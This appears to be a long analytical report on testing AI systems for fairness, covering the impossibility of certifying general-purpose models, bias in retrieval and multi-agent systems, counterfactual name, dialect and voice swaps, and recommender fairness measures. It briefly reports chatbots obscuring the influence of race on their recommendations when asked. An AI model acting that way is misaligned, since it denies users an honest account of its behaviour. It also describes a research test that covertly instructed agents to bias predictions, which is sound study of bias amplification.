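Rare harms are harder for outsiders to measure. To estimate a rate of 0.1 percent to within half its value, a tester would need at least 15,000 pairs of responses and a judge that makes very few mistakes. An outside auditor could instead choose the names, the judge and the counting method, then have the company run the test on its private conversations and return only the totals. The auditor would still have to trust the company to run the test as agreed, but the company could no longer choose a measure that made its model look good.

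## The view that no general test can certify a general-purpose system as fair

A chatbot that treats Brian and Ashley alike when they ask for a fairytale may still rank their job applications unfairly. A developer can test for that too, but people use general-purpose systems in more ways than anyone can list. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can make a large language model (LLM) fair across all its uses, even if fairness is judged by a single demanding measure. If they are right, no test could truthfully certify an LLM as fair in general. Their claim goes further than the older result that some definitions of fairness conflict.

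### Alice from Portugal

A lender can delete the sex column from a table before training a classifier, an approach called fairness through unawareness. Language models, however, learn from free text, where sensitive attributes are part of the wording.

Anthis and colleagues imagine a sentence saying that Alice had an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical. Replacing it with "a country" keeps the grammar but loses the hint that Alice went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese. Subtler clues are even harder to remove. People in groups of lower social status tend to use first-person pronouns more, and language models can guess the age, location and gender of Reddit users from their posts.

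This argument is convincing about training data, but it rules out only a weak standard of fairness. The bank in the loan example met that standard by ignoring the sex column, and it still approved women at 70 percent of the men's rate. A company can also keep some traits out of a particular prompt, for example by removing names from CVs before giving them to the model.

### Answers that replace their sources

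If somebody asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, a tester can compare how much exposure each shop gets, as in tests of recommenders. But if somebody asks how coffee beans are roasted, the chatbot can draw on many websites without sending the reader to any of them. Because no site then gets any exposure, the chatbot would pass a test that required only equal exposure.

Anthis and colleagues suggest counting the developer as another party, one that takes value from the people who wrote the pages. Their objection doesn't apply when a chatbot links to its sources, because a tester can still compare the exposure those sources get.

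### One model, many populations

Suppose a hiring model accepts every applicant with a degree. In one town, 40 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women who apply have degrees, so the acceptance rates are equal. In another town, 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women who apply have degrees, so the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.60 and the same model fails the four-fifths rule.

Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair across all populations. A trivial model that accepted every applicant would have equal acceptance rates everywhere, but it wouldn't help an employer choose whom to hire. Developers of a tool for predicting reoffending can at least aim for fairness in one district, whereas a general-purpose language model has no such target population.

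Different uses can also require a model to treat the same information in opposite ways. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know that a patient is pregnant. Removing information about sex from the model could help with lending but harm medical uses. Developers would need to change which information the model uses for one task without affecting the others, which Anthis and colleagues consider infeasible with current methods.

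The number of tests also grows quickly. OpenAI's study of user names covered 66 tasks. Testing each task in 20 countries for ten sensitive attributes would take 13,200 tests, and testing every pair of attributes would add 59,400.

### Fair parts, unfair whole

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer interviews only those who pass two screening models. Each model, used alone, would pass 50 men and 50 women. If both models pass the same 50 men but only 25 of the same women, the employer interviews 50 men and 25 women. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 1.00 for each model but 0.50 for the whole process.

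Anthis and colleagues take from Dwork and Ilvento (2019) the general point that a system combining two models is not necessarily fair, even if each model is guaranteed to be fair. This matters for chatbots because many of them also use search tools, image generators or other language models.

*Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* looks at one such combination, in which a retriever finds documents and a language model reads them before answering. The experiment worked as follows:

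1. The researchers took 100 texts and asked a model to label the sentiment of each as positive, negative or neutral.
2. They added 21 demographic cues to each text, one at a time, to make 2,100 pairs. The cues concerned race, gender, sexual orientation or age.
3. For each version, the retriever picked the four most similar items from about 140,000 online comments, which people had already labelled as toxic or not.
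4. The model read the text and the four comments, then labelled the text's sentiment. A different label within a pair counted as a failure.

| Part of the system | What changed | Pairs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Number of toxic comments retrieved | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sentiment label | 30.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Sentiment label | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B | Sentiment label | 33.0% |

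Racial cues accounted for 47 to 50 percent of the models' failures, followed by sexual orientation (23 to 27 percent), gender (11 to 15 percent) and age (8 to 10 percent). These shares partly depend on how many cues of each kind the researchers used. If ten of the 21 cues were racial, race would account for 48 percent of failures even if every cue caused failures equally often.

The researchers conclude that the retriever caused most of the failures, because the four kinds of cue ranked in the same order for the retriever and the models. But the models also read the cues directly, and the researchers did not test them without retrieval. They also did not add a harmless detail, such as a hobby, to see how often any extra words would change the label. The experiment shows that these systems are unstable, but not how much the retriever contributed. It also can't show that fair components can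 form an unfair system, since the retriever itself failed the test.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, made the missing comparison. They asked seven models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped sentences, with and without retrieved documents. These are the rates of agreement for four of the models, using web pages:

| Model | No retrieval | Keyword search | Search by meaning |
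|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 40.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 22.7% | 22.6% |

The two Llama 3 models did equally well on their own, but adding the same search tools made the smaller one much worse and the larger one slightly better. A tester who tested the models only without the tools would have had no reason to prefer either.

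Even the direction of the effect can depend on the test. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) also used an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but with different documents and bias measures. Retrieval lowered the model's overall bias score from 2.72 to about 2.3, but adding step-by-step reasoning to retrieval raised it to about 3.5. The effect also depends on the documents. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) found that models often amplified stereotypes in the documents they retrieved, even when the models showed little bias without retrieval.

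The behaviour of a system's parts sometimes predicts the behaviour of the whole. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a simple formula based on bias in the retrieved documents predicted bias in the answers in 17 of 24 settings. But the formula's weights differ between models, so a tester has to run the combined system to find them.

The fairness of a group of language models is also hard to predict from the fairness of its members. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which trios of models discussed cases from the Adult and German Credit datasets until they agreed. In one trio, each model alone had an accuracy gap between men and women of 0.108 to 0.115, but the group's gap was at least 0.133. Another trio had a smaller gap than any of its members. The Adult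 test used only 488 people, so fewer than ten changed answers could produce either result.

In a test with newer models, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, secretly instructed agents to favour female students when predicting who would pass a maths course. They measured the resulting bias by adding the fall in the predicted failure rate for women to the rise for men. For Gemini 3, biasing three agents one at a time had effects totalling 0.188, while biasing all three together had an effect of 0.366. In this comparison, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects for only two of the five models, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was about half the sum, although the paper describes such amplification as a general pattern.

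### What the argument leaves open

"Impossibility" here means that fairness cannot be guaranteed across all uses, so one chatbot can still be much fairer than another. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically, that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems, and that nobody has measured how far a model can satisfy the existing ones.

Some of the premises also apply to tabular classifiers. A loan model can be fair in one town and unfair in the next, or become part of an unfair process. But unlike the developer of a general-purpose system, a bank knows what its loan model is for and roughly who will apply.

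Anthis and colleagues favour tests designed for particular contexts, with the people affected taking part. They also want developers to publish information about how people use their models and how the models respond to real requests. When Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of soldiers and politicians from periods when nearly all of them were white men, in February 2024, outsiders complained that they lacked information about how the system had generated the images.

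Anthis and colleagues also suggest using language models to enforce fairness in a particular context. Parziale and Palomba (2026), in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, built a system in which several agents check an answer and revise it before the user sees it. In a preliminary evaluation, it eventually produced compliant answers in all eight configurations. But a checking model may miss the same problems as the model it checks, and Anthis and colleagues warn that this could make matters worse.

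### Whose idea of fairness?

Even when testers assess each context separately, someone must decide what counts as fair there. Barcomb and colleagues argue in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* that testers usually use Western categories and Western ideas of equality and harm, then present the result as universal. A system that passes may therefore match only one culture's values.

They also object to using the majority's results as the standard. Suppose a chatbot advises every young adult to move out of the family home as soon as they can afford it. A counterfactual test would find equal treatment, because everyone gets the same advice. The advice could still be poor in a community where several generations usually live together, and a test that only compares minority users' results with the majority's would not detect this.

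Adding more groups to a dataset doesn't solve every such problem, because communities can want incompatible things. One may demand full transparency about how a system works, while another regards some of its knowledge as its own and doesn't want it disclosed. A community may also not want the system at all, but a fairness test can't record that refusal because it is normally designed on the assumption that someone will use the system. For example, residents may be subject to a predictive policing tool they never agreed to.

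Barcomb and colleagues offer a research agenda, not an experiment, and they do not measure how often a Western fairness test gives the wrong result outside the West. Their strongest practical proposal is to let affected communities help define the test, including what counts as a failure.

### Eighteen people write their own criteria

Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, tried something similar with 18 people who had no training in AI. Each spent about 95 minutes on a model that predicted good or bad credit from the German Credit data. The participants first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight existing measures and helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check.

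The participants produced 47 criteria:

| Kind of criterion | Number |
|---|---|
| Uses one existing measure | 15 |
| Combines existing measures | 8 |
| Defines a new measure of outcomes | 6 |
| Sets rules for how the model may use information | 18 |

Many participants wanted to protect people whom a standard test would overlook. Only two of the 15 criteria in the first row concerned age or gender. Others covered traits such as having an unskilled job, and some participants wanted to protect people with more than two dependants. One participant protected applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, although credit tests usually protect only the young.

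Participants were also strict. Most accepted a deviation of no more than 20 percent from their ideal, and everyone who combined measures required the model to pass all of them. One participant wanted men and women to be equally likely to get a good rating, and each person's rating to stay the same if only their gender changed. Both banks in the loan example would fail this combined test, the first on approval rates and the second on the flip test.

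Ten of the 18 rules about information excluded certain features from training. People can check whether a credit model with 20 columns follows such a rule, but the rule relies on unawareness, which Alice rules out for language models. Affected people could still help set criteria for a chatbot, but they would probably need to judge its answers instead of its inputs.

The study shows that people without technical training can write usable criteria. It doesn't show how to combine 18 people's criteria into one decision, because each participant worked alone. The researchers recruited participants through a university and explained the standard measures to them before they wrote their own, which may have influenced what they wrote. The sex codes in the German Credit data are unreliable, so the criteria on gender may not have tested what participants intended.

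### Testing one use at a time

A company can decide whether to release a product without knowing that its language model is fair in every use. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, cites the impossibility argument and agrees that testing a model in general is inadequate. Bouchard proposes testing a use case, defined as one model together with one population of prompts, such as a clinic's notes with an instruction to summarise them.

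The tester then chooses measures to suit the task. Bouchard recommends comparing how often the system wrongly leaves out people from each group if it decides who gets help, and how often it wrongly flags them if it decides whom to penalise. In experiments with five models and five sets of prompts, the results varied far more between sets of prompts than between models, which supports testing each use separately. A good score on a public benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of how fair a company's own product is.

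*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for stating such limited claims precisely. The tester describes a population of prompts, and the program draws independent random samples from it. The program then uses the number of acceptable answers to calculate a range that should contain the true rate, with a stated level of confidence.

Suppose a housing association wants a language model to rate the urgency of tenants' repair requests. It draws 1,000 past requests at random and submits each one under two names. Staff find five pairs in which the ratings differ enough to delay a repair. That is a failure rate of 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.2 percent. If the association had decided in advance to accept a rate of no more than 2 percent, it could reasonably release the system, provided it had no other concerns.

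This approach largely avoids the problem that fair components can combine into an unfair system, because the association can test the complete system, including any retriever. The association would have to repeat the test after changing the model or the documents. The result covers only the names it tried and the failures its staff recognised, so tenants should help decide what counts as a harmful delay.

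The association should also check the rate for each group of tenants. If 50 of the 1,000 requests came from tenants who write little English, and all five failures were among them, the failure rate for that group would be 10 percent. The association would need a larger sample of requests from these tenants before deciding.

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has a harder task. An average failure rate estimated from a sample of last month's conversations would reflect only last month's users and what they asked. The sample might not include a rare but important use, such as help with an asylum claim.

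## Can a person's group be changed while everything else stays the same?

The housing association that submits each repair request under two names assumes that the names differ only in the group they suggest. Testers who change the group column in a table or add a stutter to a recording likewise assume that nothing else changes. If something else does change, a different output may be a reasonable response to it. Tests on real speakers don't need edited pairs, but the groups may also differ in age, vocabulary or microphones.

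### Unlikely people in tables

The Adult census table has a column for family relationships, with values such as "husband" and "wife". Flipping only the sex entry can produce a female husband, a combination that hardly ever occurs in the 1994 survey data. A classifier has learned little about such records, so its prediction may change because the combination is rare.

Counterfactual fairness avoids such records by also adjusting the columns that sex influences, but this requires a causal model. Dahal and colleagues (2026), in *TabChange*, try to make believable records without one:

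1. Their method calculates the mutual information between the sensitive column and each of the others. This number measures how much one column reveals about another, and it is 0 if they are unrelated.
2. If no value is above 0.1, the method simply flips the sensitive entry.
3. Otherwise, it trains a neural network to compress each record into a list of numbers. A second network tries to guess the person's sex from the list, and the first learns to prevent this.
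4. A third network rebuilds the record from the list and whichever sex the tester supplies. Supplying the opposite sex can change related columns as well.

In the Adult dataset, sex and relationship have a mutual information of 0.27, so TabChange rewrites the record when it changes sex. Race has no mutual information above 0.1 with any other attribute, so TabChange changes only the race value.

Dahal and colleagues compared TabChange with two other generative methods in 11 cases. An edit counted as a success if it fitted patterns found in the data and was closer to the original record than the other methods' edits. TabChange had the highest success rate in eight cases, but in five of those it changed only the group column. It ranked first in three of the six cases where it rewrote records, including sex in the Adult dataset (63.9 percent, against 32.8 percent for the next best method). For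 sex in a newer census table, it succeeded 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 97.4 percent for an older method.

The threshold can also miss implausible records. In German Credit, sex had little mutual information with any other column, so TabChange flipped it, but only 45 percent of the flipped records fitted the patterns.

Making an edited record realistic can make the test result harder to interpret. Suppose TabChange changes an applicant's sex from male to female and also cuts the working week from 45 hours to 38, because women in the data work fewer hours. If the bank's program then refuses the loan, the tester can't tell whether the change in sex or the shorter week was responsible. Changing only the sex column does show whether the program's decision depends on that column, even if the edited record is unrealistic.

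Some philosophers object to the idea of changing only a person's sex or race. In *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that social relations and meanings are part of what makes someone a man or a woman, so sex isn't a separate cause of a person's other traits. On this view, an employer who penalises a career break for childbirth is already discriminating by sex, and a test that holds the break constant would miss it. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) that counterfactuals about race might require an incoherent theory of what race is. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) responds to such objections with "backtracking" counterfactuals, which do not assume that a social category can change on its own.

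The objection matters little when a flip test only checks whether a program uses a column, but it is much stronger against the claim that the test shows how the same person would have fared in another group.

### What else a name suggests

Text has no sex column to change, so testers often change a name. Replacing "Emily" with "Fatima" may suggest a different religion and ethnic background, and replacing it with "Ethel" suggests somebody decades older. Names also suggest social class. If a chatbot recommends a lower salary to one user than to another, it may be responding to any of these differences.

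Testers usually control for this by using many names. *AgentFairBench* (2026) uses five names for each combination of race and gender, and keeps the surname the same where possible when only gender should change. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) uses 40 pairs of names and repeats its analysis with each name left out in turn, but acknowledges that this can't separate race from class. Averaging over many names removes the quirks of individual ones, but it doesn't remove the class difference if most names on one list sound working-class. A tester could instead ask people what age, class and religion they associate with each name, then choose lists that match on those traits.

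Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether names give the same results as other cues of race. They sent three models requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. They took names from three lists, with 50 for each combination of race and gender, and the lists produced almost identical results. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two of the four kinds of cue gave race gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap.

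One reason is that the models often failed to associate a name with a group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users from their names only 9 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the list. A name test may therefore find no gap because the model didn't link the name to a group. Another model, OLMo-2, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three, probably because it was reacting to the wording itself.

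### Rewriting a question in another dialect

Rewriting a request in another dialect changes the request itself, so it can also change the meaning. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to turn exam questions into African American English. One question was which statement about a computing procedure "is true". In the rewrite, "is true" became "hold weight", and translating that back into standard English produced "is significant". One of the answer options also changed, from procedures in "a different language" to "a foreign language", which is misleading when the subject is programming languages.

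To see how often this happened, the team translated 100 rewritten questions back and compared them with the originals. Two people and a language model judged that 93.7 percent had kept their meaning. GPT-4's accuracy on social science fell 14 points, from 85.3 to 71.1 percent, and changed meanings would account for only about six of those points even if each one turned a right answer into a wrong one. On logic questions, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, so the same rate of changed meanings could explain the entire drop.

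*The Dialect Tax* (2026) checks for changes in meaning by comparing the embeddings of each pair, and finds average similarities above 0.98 for all five dialects in one of its datasets. This makes widespread changes in meaning unlikely, but a few questions could have changed without lowering the average much.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) includes a stricter check, which translates posts from the dialect into standard English and back. It keeps only posts that a model gives the same sentiment label in the original and back-translated versions, on the assumption that translation hasn't distorted these. Between 82 and 95 percent of the original disagreement between the labels for dialect and standard English remained. Translation errors therefore probably explain only a small part of the gap, although standard English may also sound more formal, and a model could be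 responding to that.

### Three ways to vary a voice

In a recording, the same sound waves convey the words and the speaker's identity, accent and emotion. Lin and colleagues conclude that no current method can change a speaker's group and nothing else. Testers choose between three imperfect designs:

| Design | What stays the same | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Different people read one script | The words | Control over individual voices, emotion and microphones, and each person's own choice of words |
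| Software reads the script in several synthetic voices | The words, the recording conditions and, if the tester specifies it, the emotion | The variety of real speakers and possibly the real accent |
| Voice conversion alters an existing recording | The words and much of the delivery | A natural signal, because conversion leaves traces in the sound |

The first design, which *VIBE* used, requires many speakers to average out individual differences. Even with a large collection such as Fair-Speech, a tester can't show that two groups differ only in the trait of interest, so Herron and colleagues advise accounting for as many recorded traits as possible.

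Voice conversion avoids this problem by starting from one person's recording. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) describes a study in which participants could hear how a speech model answered them when their voice was converted to another accent or gender. But ordinary conversion keeps the original speaker's accent, as Lin and colleagues point out, so it suits tests of gender better than tests of accent. They also warn that a model may react to traces of the processing instead of the new voice.

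Voice conversion can also remove a cue to the speaker's gender. In *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models* (2025), researchers made voices sound gender-neutral, but the models still gave male-oriented answers. The speaker's audible gender was therefore probably not the cause.

Synthetic voices are cheap and give the tester the most control, but a single voice often has to represent a whole group. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) cloned 12 people's voices, one man and one woman for each of six accents. They checked that a recogniser transcribed all the accents about equally well and that software rated them as equally natural. Answers to the Eastern European woman's voice were the least helpful, scoring 3.15 out of 5 compared with 3.62 for the Southern British woman's. The gap could come from accent and gender,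 or from something particular to that woman's voice or the way the software cloned it.

### BiasInEar

The BiasInEar dataset applies the synthetic design to general-knowledge questions. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) took 400 multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese and Korean and had speech software read them in seven accents, each in a male and a female voice. They used both the original and the reversed order of the answer options, which gave 11,200 spoken questions. They then tested nine audio language models on these questions.

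Accent and gender had little effect. With the options in their original order, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered 80 to 82 percent of the English questions correctly for every combination of accent and gender. Reversing the options lowered its accuracy by as much as 6.75 points, for one of the Chinese voices. Someone testing for bias without accounting for option order could mistake this effect for a difference between groups.

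The accent effect may be small partly because Wei and colleagues specified each accent in a written instruction to the speech software, which may have produced a mild version that the models could easily understand. To check, they cloned the voices of three real speakers, one each with an American, British and Indian accent, and measured how much each model's uncertainty shifted between accents. They report that the patterns closely matched those from the original voices, which is true for four of the five models. For Gemma 3n E2B, the shift was 0.125 with the original voices and 0.027 with the clones. Because each accent had only one speaker, the check also can't separate the effect of the accent from that of the individual speaker.

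### When voice and meaning overlap inside a model

Even a perfect voice swap might change how the model represents the meaning of what was said. An audio model converts a recording into a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Some directions correspond to the words and others to the voice. If these directions overlap, changing the voice also shifts the part of the representation that later steps use to work out what the person said.

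Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, proved that this overlap sets a floor under the average disparity between groups. Their proposition concerns linear probes, which are simple formulas that calculate a score as a weighted sum of the numbers:

D² ≥ ρ² × (δ² / m) × Λ

- D² is the squared difference between two groups' average scores, averaged over many random probes.
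- ρ² is the share of the probe that lies in the word directions.
- δ is the distance between the two groups' average positions in the space.
- m is the number of word directions, which equals the number of voice directions.
- Λ is the overlap, from 0 if the word and voice directions are perpendicular to 1 if they coincide. It is the average of cos²θ over the m angles θ between them.

Suppose δ and ρ are both 1 and m is 8. With an overlap of 0.5, D² is at least 0.0625, so the typical difference between groups is at least 0.25. Reducing the overlap to 0.08 lowers this minimum difference to 0.10.

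The proof assumes that the representation is a sum of uncorrelated parts for words, voice and expression, plus noise. It also assumes that the groups differ only in voice and that every group says the same texts in the same styles. The floor applies to an average over random probes and random directions in which the groups might differ, so a particular probe could still treat two groups equally. A second result covers every sufficiently word-focused probe, but only if the overlap is large and the groups differ along the voice direction that overlaps most with the words.

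Shamsaie and Modarressi measured overlaps of 0.29 to 0.56 in ten open models. The overlap correlated strongly with the disparity of random probes (r = 0.93), as expected from the formula. The correlation is weaker evidence about finished products, because they don't use random probes.

They also tested two closed voice assistants on spoken comprehension questions, using 120 texts and 24 synthetic voices. The table shows the share of correct answers:

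| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The gaps between the American and Mandarin-accented voices are 5.7 and 4.8 points, and the assistants made about 1.9 times as many errors for the Mandarin-accented voices. BiasInEar has no Spanish- or Mandarin-accented English, which may be one reason it found smaller differences.

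The audit can't show that entanglement caused these gaps, because the team couldn't access the closed models' representations to measure the overlap. A single Google speech program also produced all the voices. If it pronounced words less clearly in a Mandarin accent, both assistants would have made more errors, because they received the same recordings. Shamsaie and Modarressi argue that the gap in OpenAI's model rules out a quirk shared only by Google's products, but it doesn't rule out this problem with the recordings.

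### A user with somebody else's history

A recommender's data about a user is mainly what they have watched, bought or played, and this history can reveal their sex. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) describes a method that uses language models to infer a user's gender from a list of films. If a tester changes a man's recorded sex but keeps his films, the edited profile describes a woman with his exact history. Such a woman may exist, but she probably isn't typical of the women who use the service.

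*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) uses this kind of edit to test recommenders built on language models. It keeps a user's preferences fixed and changes only the sentence saying whether the user is a woman or a man. This is a reasonable way to test whether the label affects recommendations when the model already knows the person's tastes. The test would not detect a service that works badly for women because it does poorly on the films they tend to watch.

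To rewrite the man's history, a tester has to guess what he would have watched as a woman. *DifFaiRec* (2024) trains a model to map users from one group to the other, because no real user switches groups and close matches are hard to find. *Interactive Counterfactual Exploration of Algorithmic Harms in Recommender Systems* (2024) instead looks for the real user of the other gender with the most similar preferences. The matched user is real, but matching on preferences again removes the differences in taste through which a recommender might disadvantage women.

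### Comparing swapped inputs with real people

A tester could settle much of this dispute by testing the same system on swapped inputs and on inputs from matched real people, then comparing the gaps between groups in the two tests. For speech, speakers of two different accents, matched as closely as possible for age, sex and education, would record the same sentences on similar equipment. Software would then read those sentences in synthetic versions of both accents.

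Suppose a recogniser's word error rates are 12 and 7 percent for the two groups of real speakers, a gap of five points. If the rates for the synthetic voices are 9 and 4 percent, the synthetic test underestimates the errors but measures the gap correctly. If they are 6 and 4 percent, it also underestimates the gap, at two points instead of five.

Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) provide a model for such an experiment in *Synthetic Twins*, although they did not compare groups. They made sets of synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings and ran the copies and the originals through the same speech recognisers. They calculated how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate a recogniser's error rate as accurately as each synthetic set. A set read in one program's standard voices was as accurate as about nine real recordings. The best set, which cloned each speaker's voice and imitated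 the original microphone and background noise, was as accurate as 70 to 122, depending on the recognisers used.

A voice clone can closely resemble the speaker and still produce a misleading error rate. The program whose clones most resembled the speakers also best reproduced which sentences were hard, but the error rate on its clones was 10 points too low. A discrepancy of that size could hide or exaggerate an accent gap if it affected one group more than the other.

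Shamsaie and Modarressi come closer to the needed comparison. Across 40 combinations of open model and group, the disparities measured with synthetic voices fell in much the same order as those measured with real speech, with a correlation of 0.86. But the order could match even if the synthetic gaps were twice as large as the real ones, and the check did not include the two closed assistants.

Text and recommender systems would need similar experiments. Testers could compare questions rewritten in a dialect with questions written by its speakers, and edited profiles with those of matched real users. They should report the gap between real groups both with and without matching, because matching on income or education can remove differences that result from discrimination. If swaps produced gaps similar to those between real groups across several systems, developers could reasonably use the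 cheaper swaps for routine checks. If not, the gap between real groups would be better evidence of what users experience, and swaps could still help find the cause.

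## When is a different output an unfair one?

Even if a tester could change only a user's sex, they would still have to judge whether a difference between the two outputs was unfair. A changed loan decision means that one applicant has lost a loan because of their sex, but a changed playlist is harder to judge because it might be worse, suit the listener better, or differ only by chance. Chen and colleagues point out that different definitions of fairness can require different test oracles, the rules for deciding what counts as a fault. Two testers can therefore disagree about whether the same pair of playlists shows a fault in the recommender.

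### How much did the list change?

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, introduced FaiRLLM, a test for language models that recommend songs or films. It works as follows:

1. The tester writes as a fan of a particular singer or film director and asks for 20 titles.
2. The tester repeats the request with one trait added, for example "a female fan".
3. A program divides the number of titles on both lists by the number on either list. The result, called Jaccard similarity, is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.
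4. The program averages the similarity over 500 singers or directors for each value of the trait, such as "female" and "male".
5. The unfairness score is the highest of these averages minus the lowest.

When ChatGPT recommended films, the average similarity ranged from 0.33 to 0.49 across racial groups, or roughly 10 to 13 shared films in lists of 20. For music, it ranged only from 0.74 to 0.75.

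Zhang, Bao and colleagues call the groups with lower similarity disadvantaged, but a low score shows only that the list changed more. In one of their checks, similarity for films fell when they wrote the prompts in Chinese, because ChatGPT returned a mixture of Chinese and English titles. The language of a title doesn't affect the quality of the film, so this drop in similarity doesn't show that the recommendations were worse.

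The score can also miss obvious stereotyping. Suppose a model replaces every film with a romance when the user is a woman, and with a war film when the user is a man. Both lists then have a similarity of 0 to the original, so the difference between the groups is 0 and the model gets a perfect score.

### Did the user get a worse list?

Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, object that a changed list may simply be better personalised. They compare the recommendations with what users went on to like. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a model recommends five songs to a listener, first without knowing her sex and then with it:

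| | Sex not stated | Sex stated |
|---|---|---|
| Songs recommended | A, B, C, D, E | A, F, G, H, I |
| Songs she later liked | A, B | A, F |

The lists share one song in five, and their Jaccard similarity is 1/9, or 0.11. Each list contains two songs she likes, in first and second place, so she is no worse off, even though a tester who looked only at the change would see a large effect.

CFaiRLLM's formula doesn't quite capture this. It removes the songs she didn't like and then measures the overlap between what is left. Here that means comparing A and B with A and F, for a similarity of 1/3, although the two lists are equally good. Deldjoo and Nazary (2024), in *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness*, use a more direct measure:

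change in benefit = benefit with the trait stated − benefit without it

The benefit can be the share of recommended songs that the user likes. That share is 2/5 for both lists, so the change is 0. The tester then compares the average change in each group. In the paper's example, stating users' sex raises the benefit by 0.12 for men and lowers it by 0.15 for women, a gap of 0.27.

The choice of oracle can affect which model looks fairer. Deldjoo and Di Noia report that GPT-3.5 seemed fairer than GPT-4o mini when they compared whole lists, but that GPT-4o mini was generally fairer when they compared only the items users liked.

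They also report that unfairness scores were 3 to 10 times lower when they counted only liked items. This is misleading because the similarities were also much lower, which left less room for a gap. In one setting, the similarity was 0.68 for men and 0.61 for women for whole lists, and 0.068 and 0.053 for liked films. The gap shrank in absolute terms but grew from 9 to 22 percent of the men's score. In another setting, the gap was 21 times as large for liked films as for whole lists.

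### What a tester has to know about preferences

Deldjoo and Di Noia split each user's history by date, described the earlier part to the model, and used the later part to judge its recommendations. The 150 film users had only about 27 later ratings each, so most films a model could recommend had no rating from the user, and a film the user would have loved counted as a miss if they had never watched it.

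Feedback loops can also distort a user's history. If an older service mostly showed women romances, a model that stereotypes women will seem to predict their tastes accurately.

Small samples make the results hard to interpret. Deldjoo and Nazary tested 80 film users and found no significant gap between men and women. One of the 12 comparisons they published was significant, a gap of 0.055 between age groups. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result nearly half the time. They present the experiment as an illustration of their method and acknowledge that any threshold for concern is subjective.

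Recommendation lists can also change by chance. Ma and colleagues note that many studies of recommenders built on language models report a single run, so it is unclear how stable the gaps are. Zhang, Bao and colleagues set ChatGPT's randomness to zero, but an extra word in the prompt could still alter the list. Adding an irrelevant trait, as in "a left-handed fan", would show how much the list changes when any word is added.

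Even a list that pleases the user may be objectionable if she didn't want the service to consider her race or sex. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (*Stereotype or Personalization?*, 2024) found that several popular chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations, both to users who stated their race and to users who only hinted at it. When users asked about the influence of race, the chatbots obscured it. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should disclose it. Disclosure would let users object, and a tester can check for it by comparing a chatbot's explanation with how its recommendations change when the user's race is swapped.

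### When groups should get different answers

For some questions, treating groups alike is a mistake. The US military draft applies to men but not women, and a chatbot that denied this would be wrong. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) use "difference awareness" to mean the ability to treat groups differently when appropriate. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were designed to reward equal treatment.

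They distinguish three kinds of test:

- **Descriptive tests** have answers based on facts. One question concerns a shop that bans headwear at work, and the model has to say whether the shop may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. US law generally requires an employer to accommodate the hijab.
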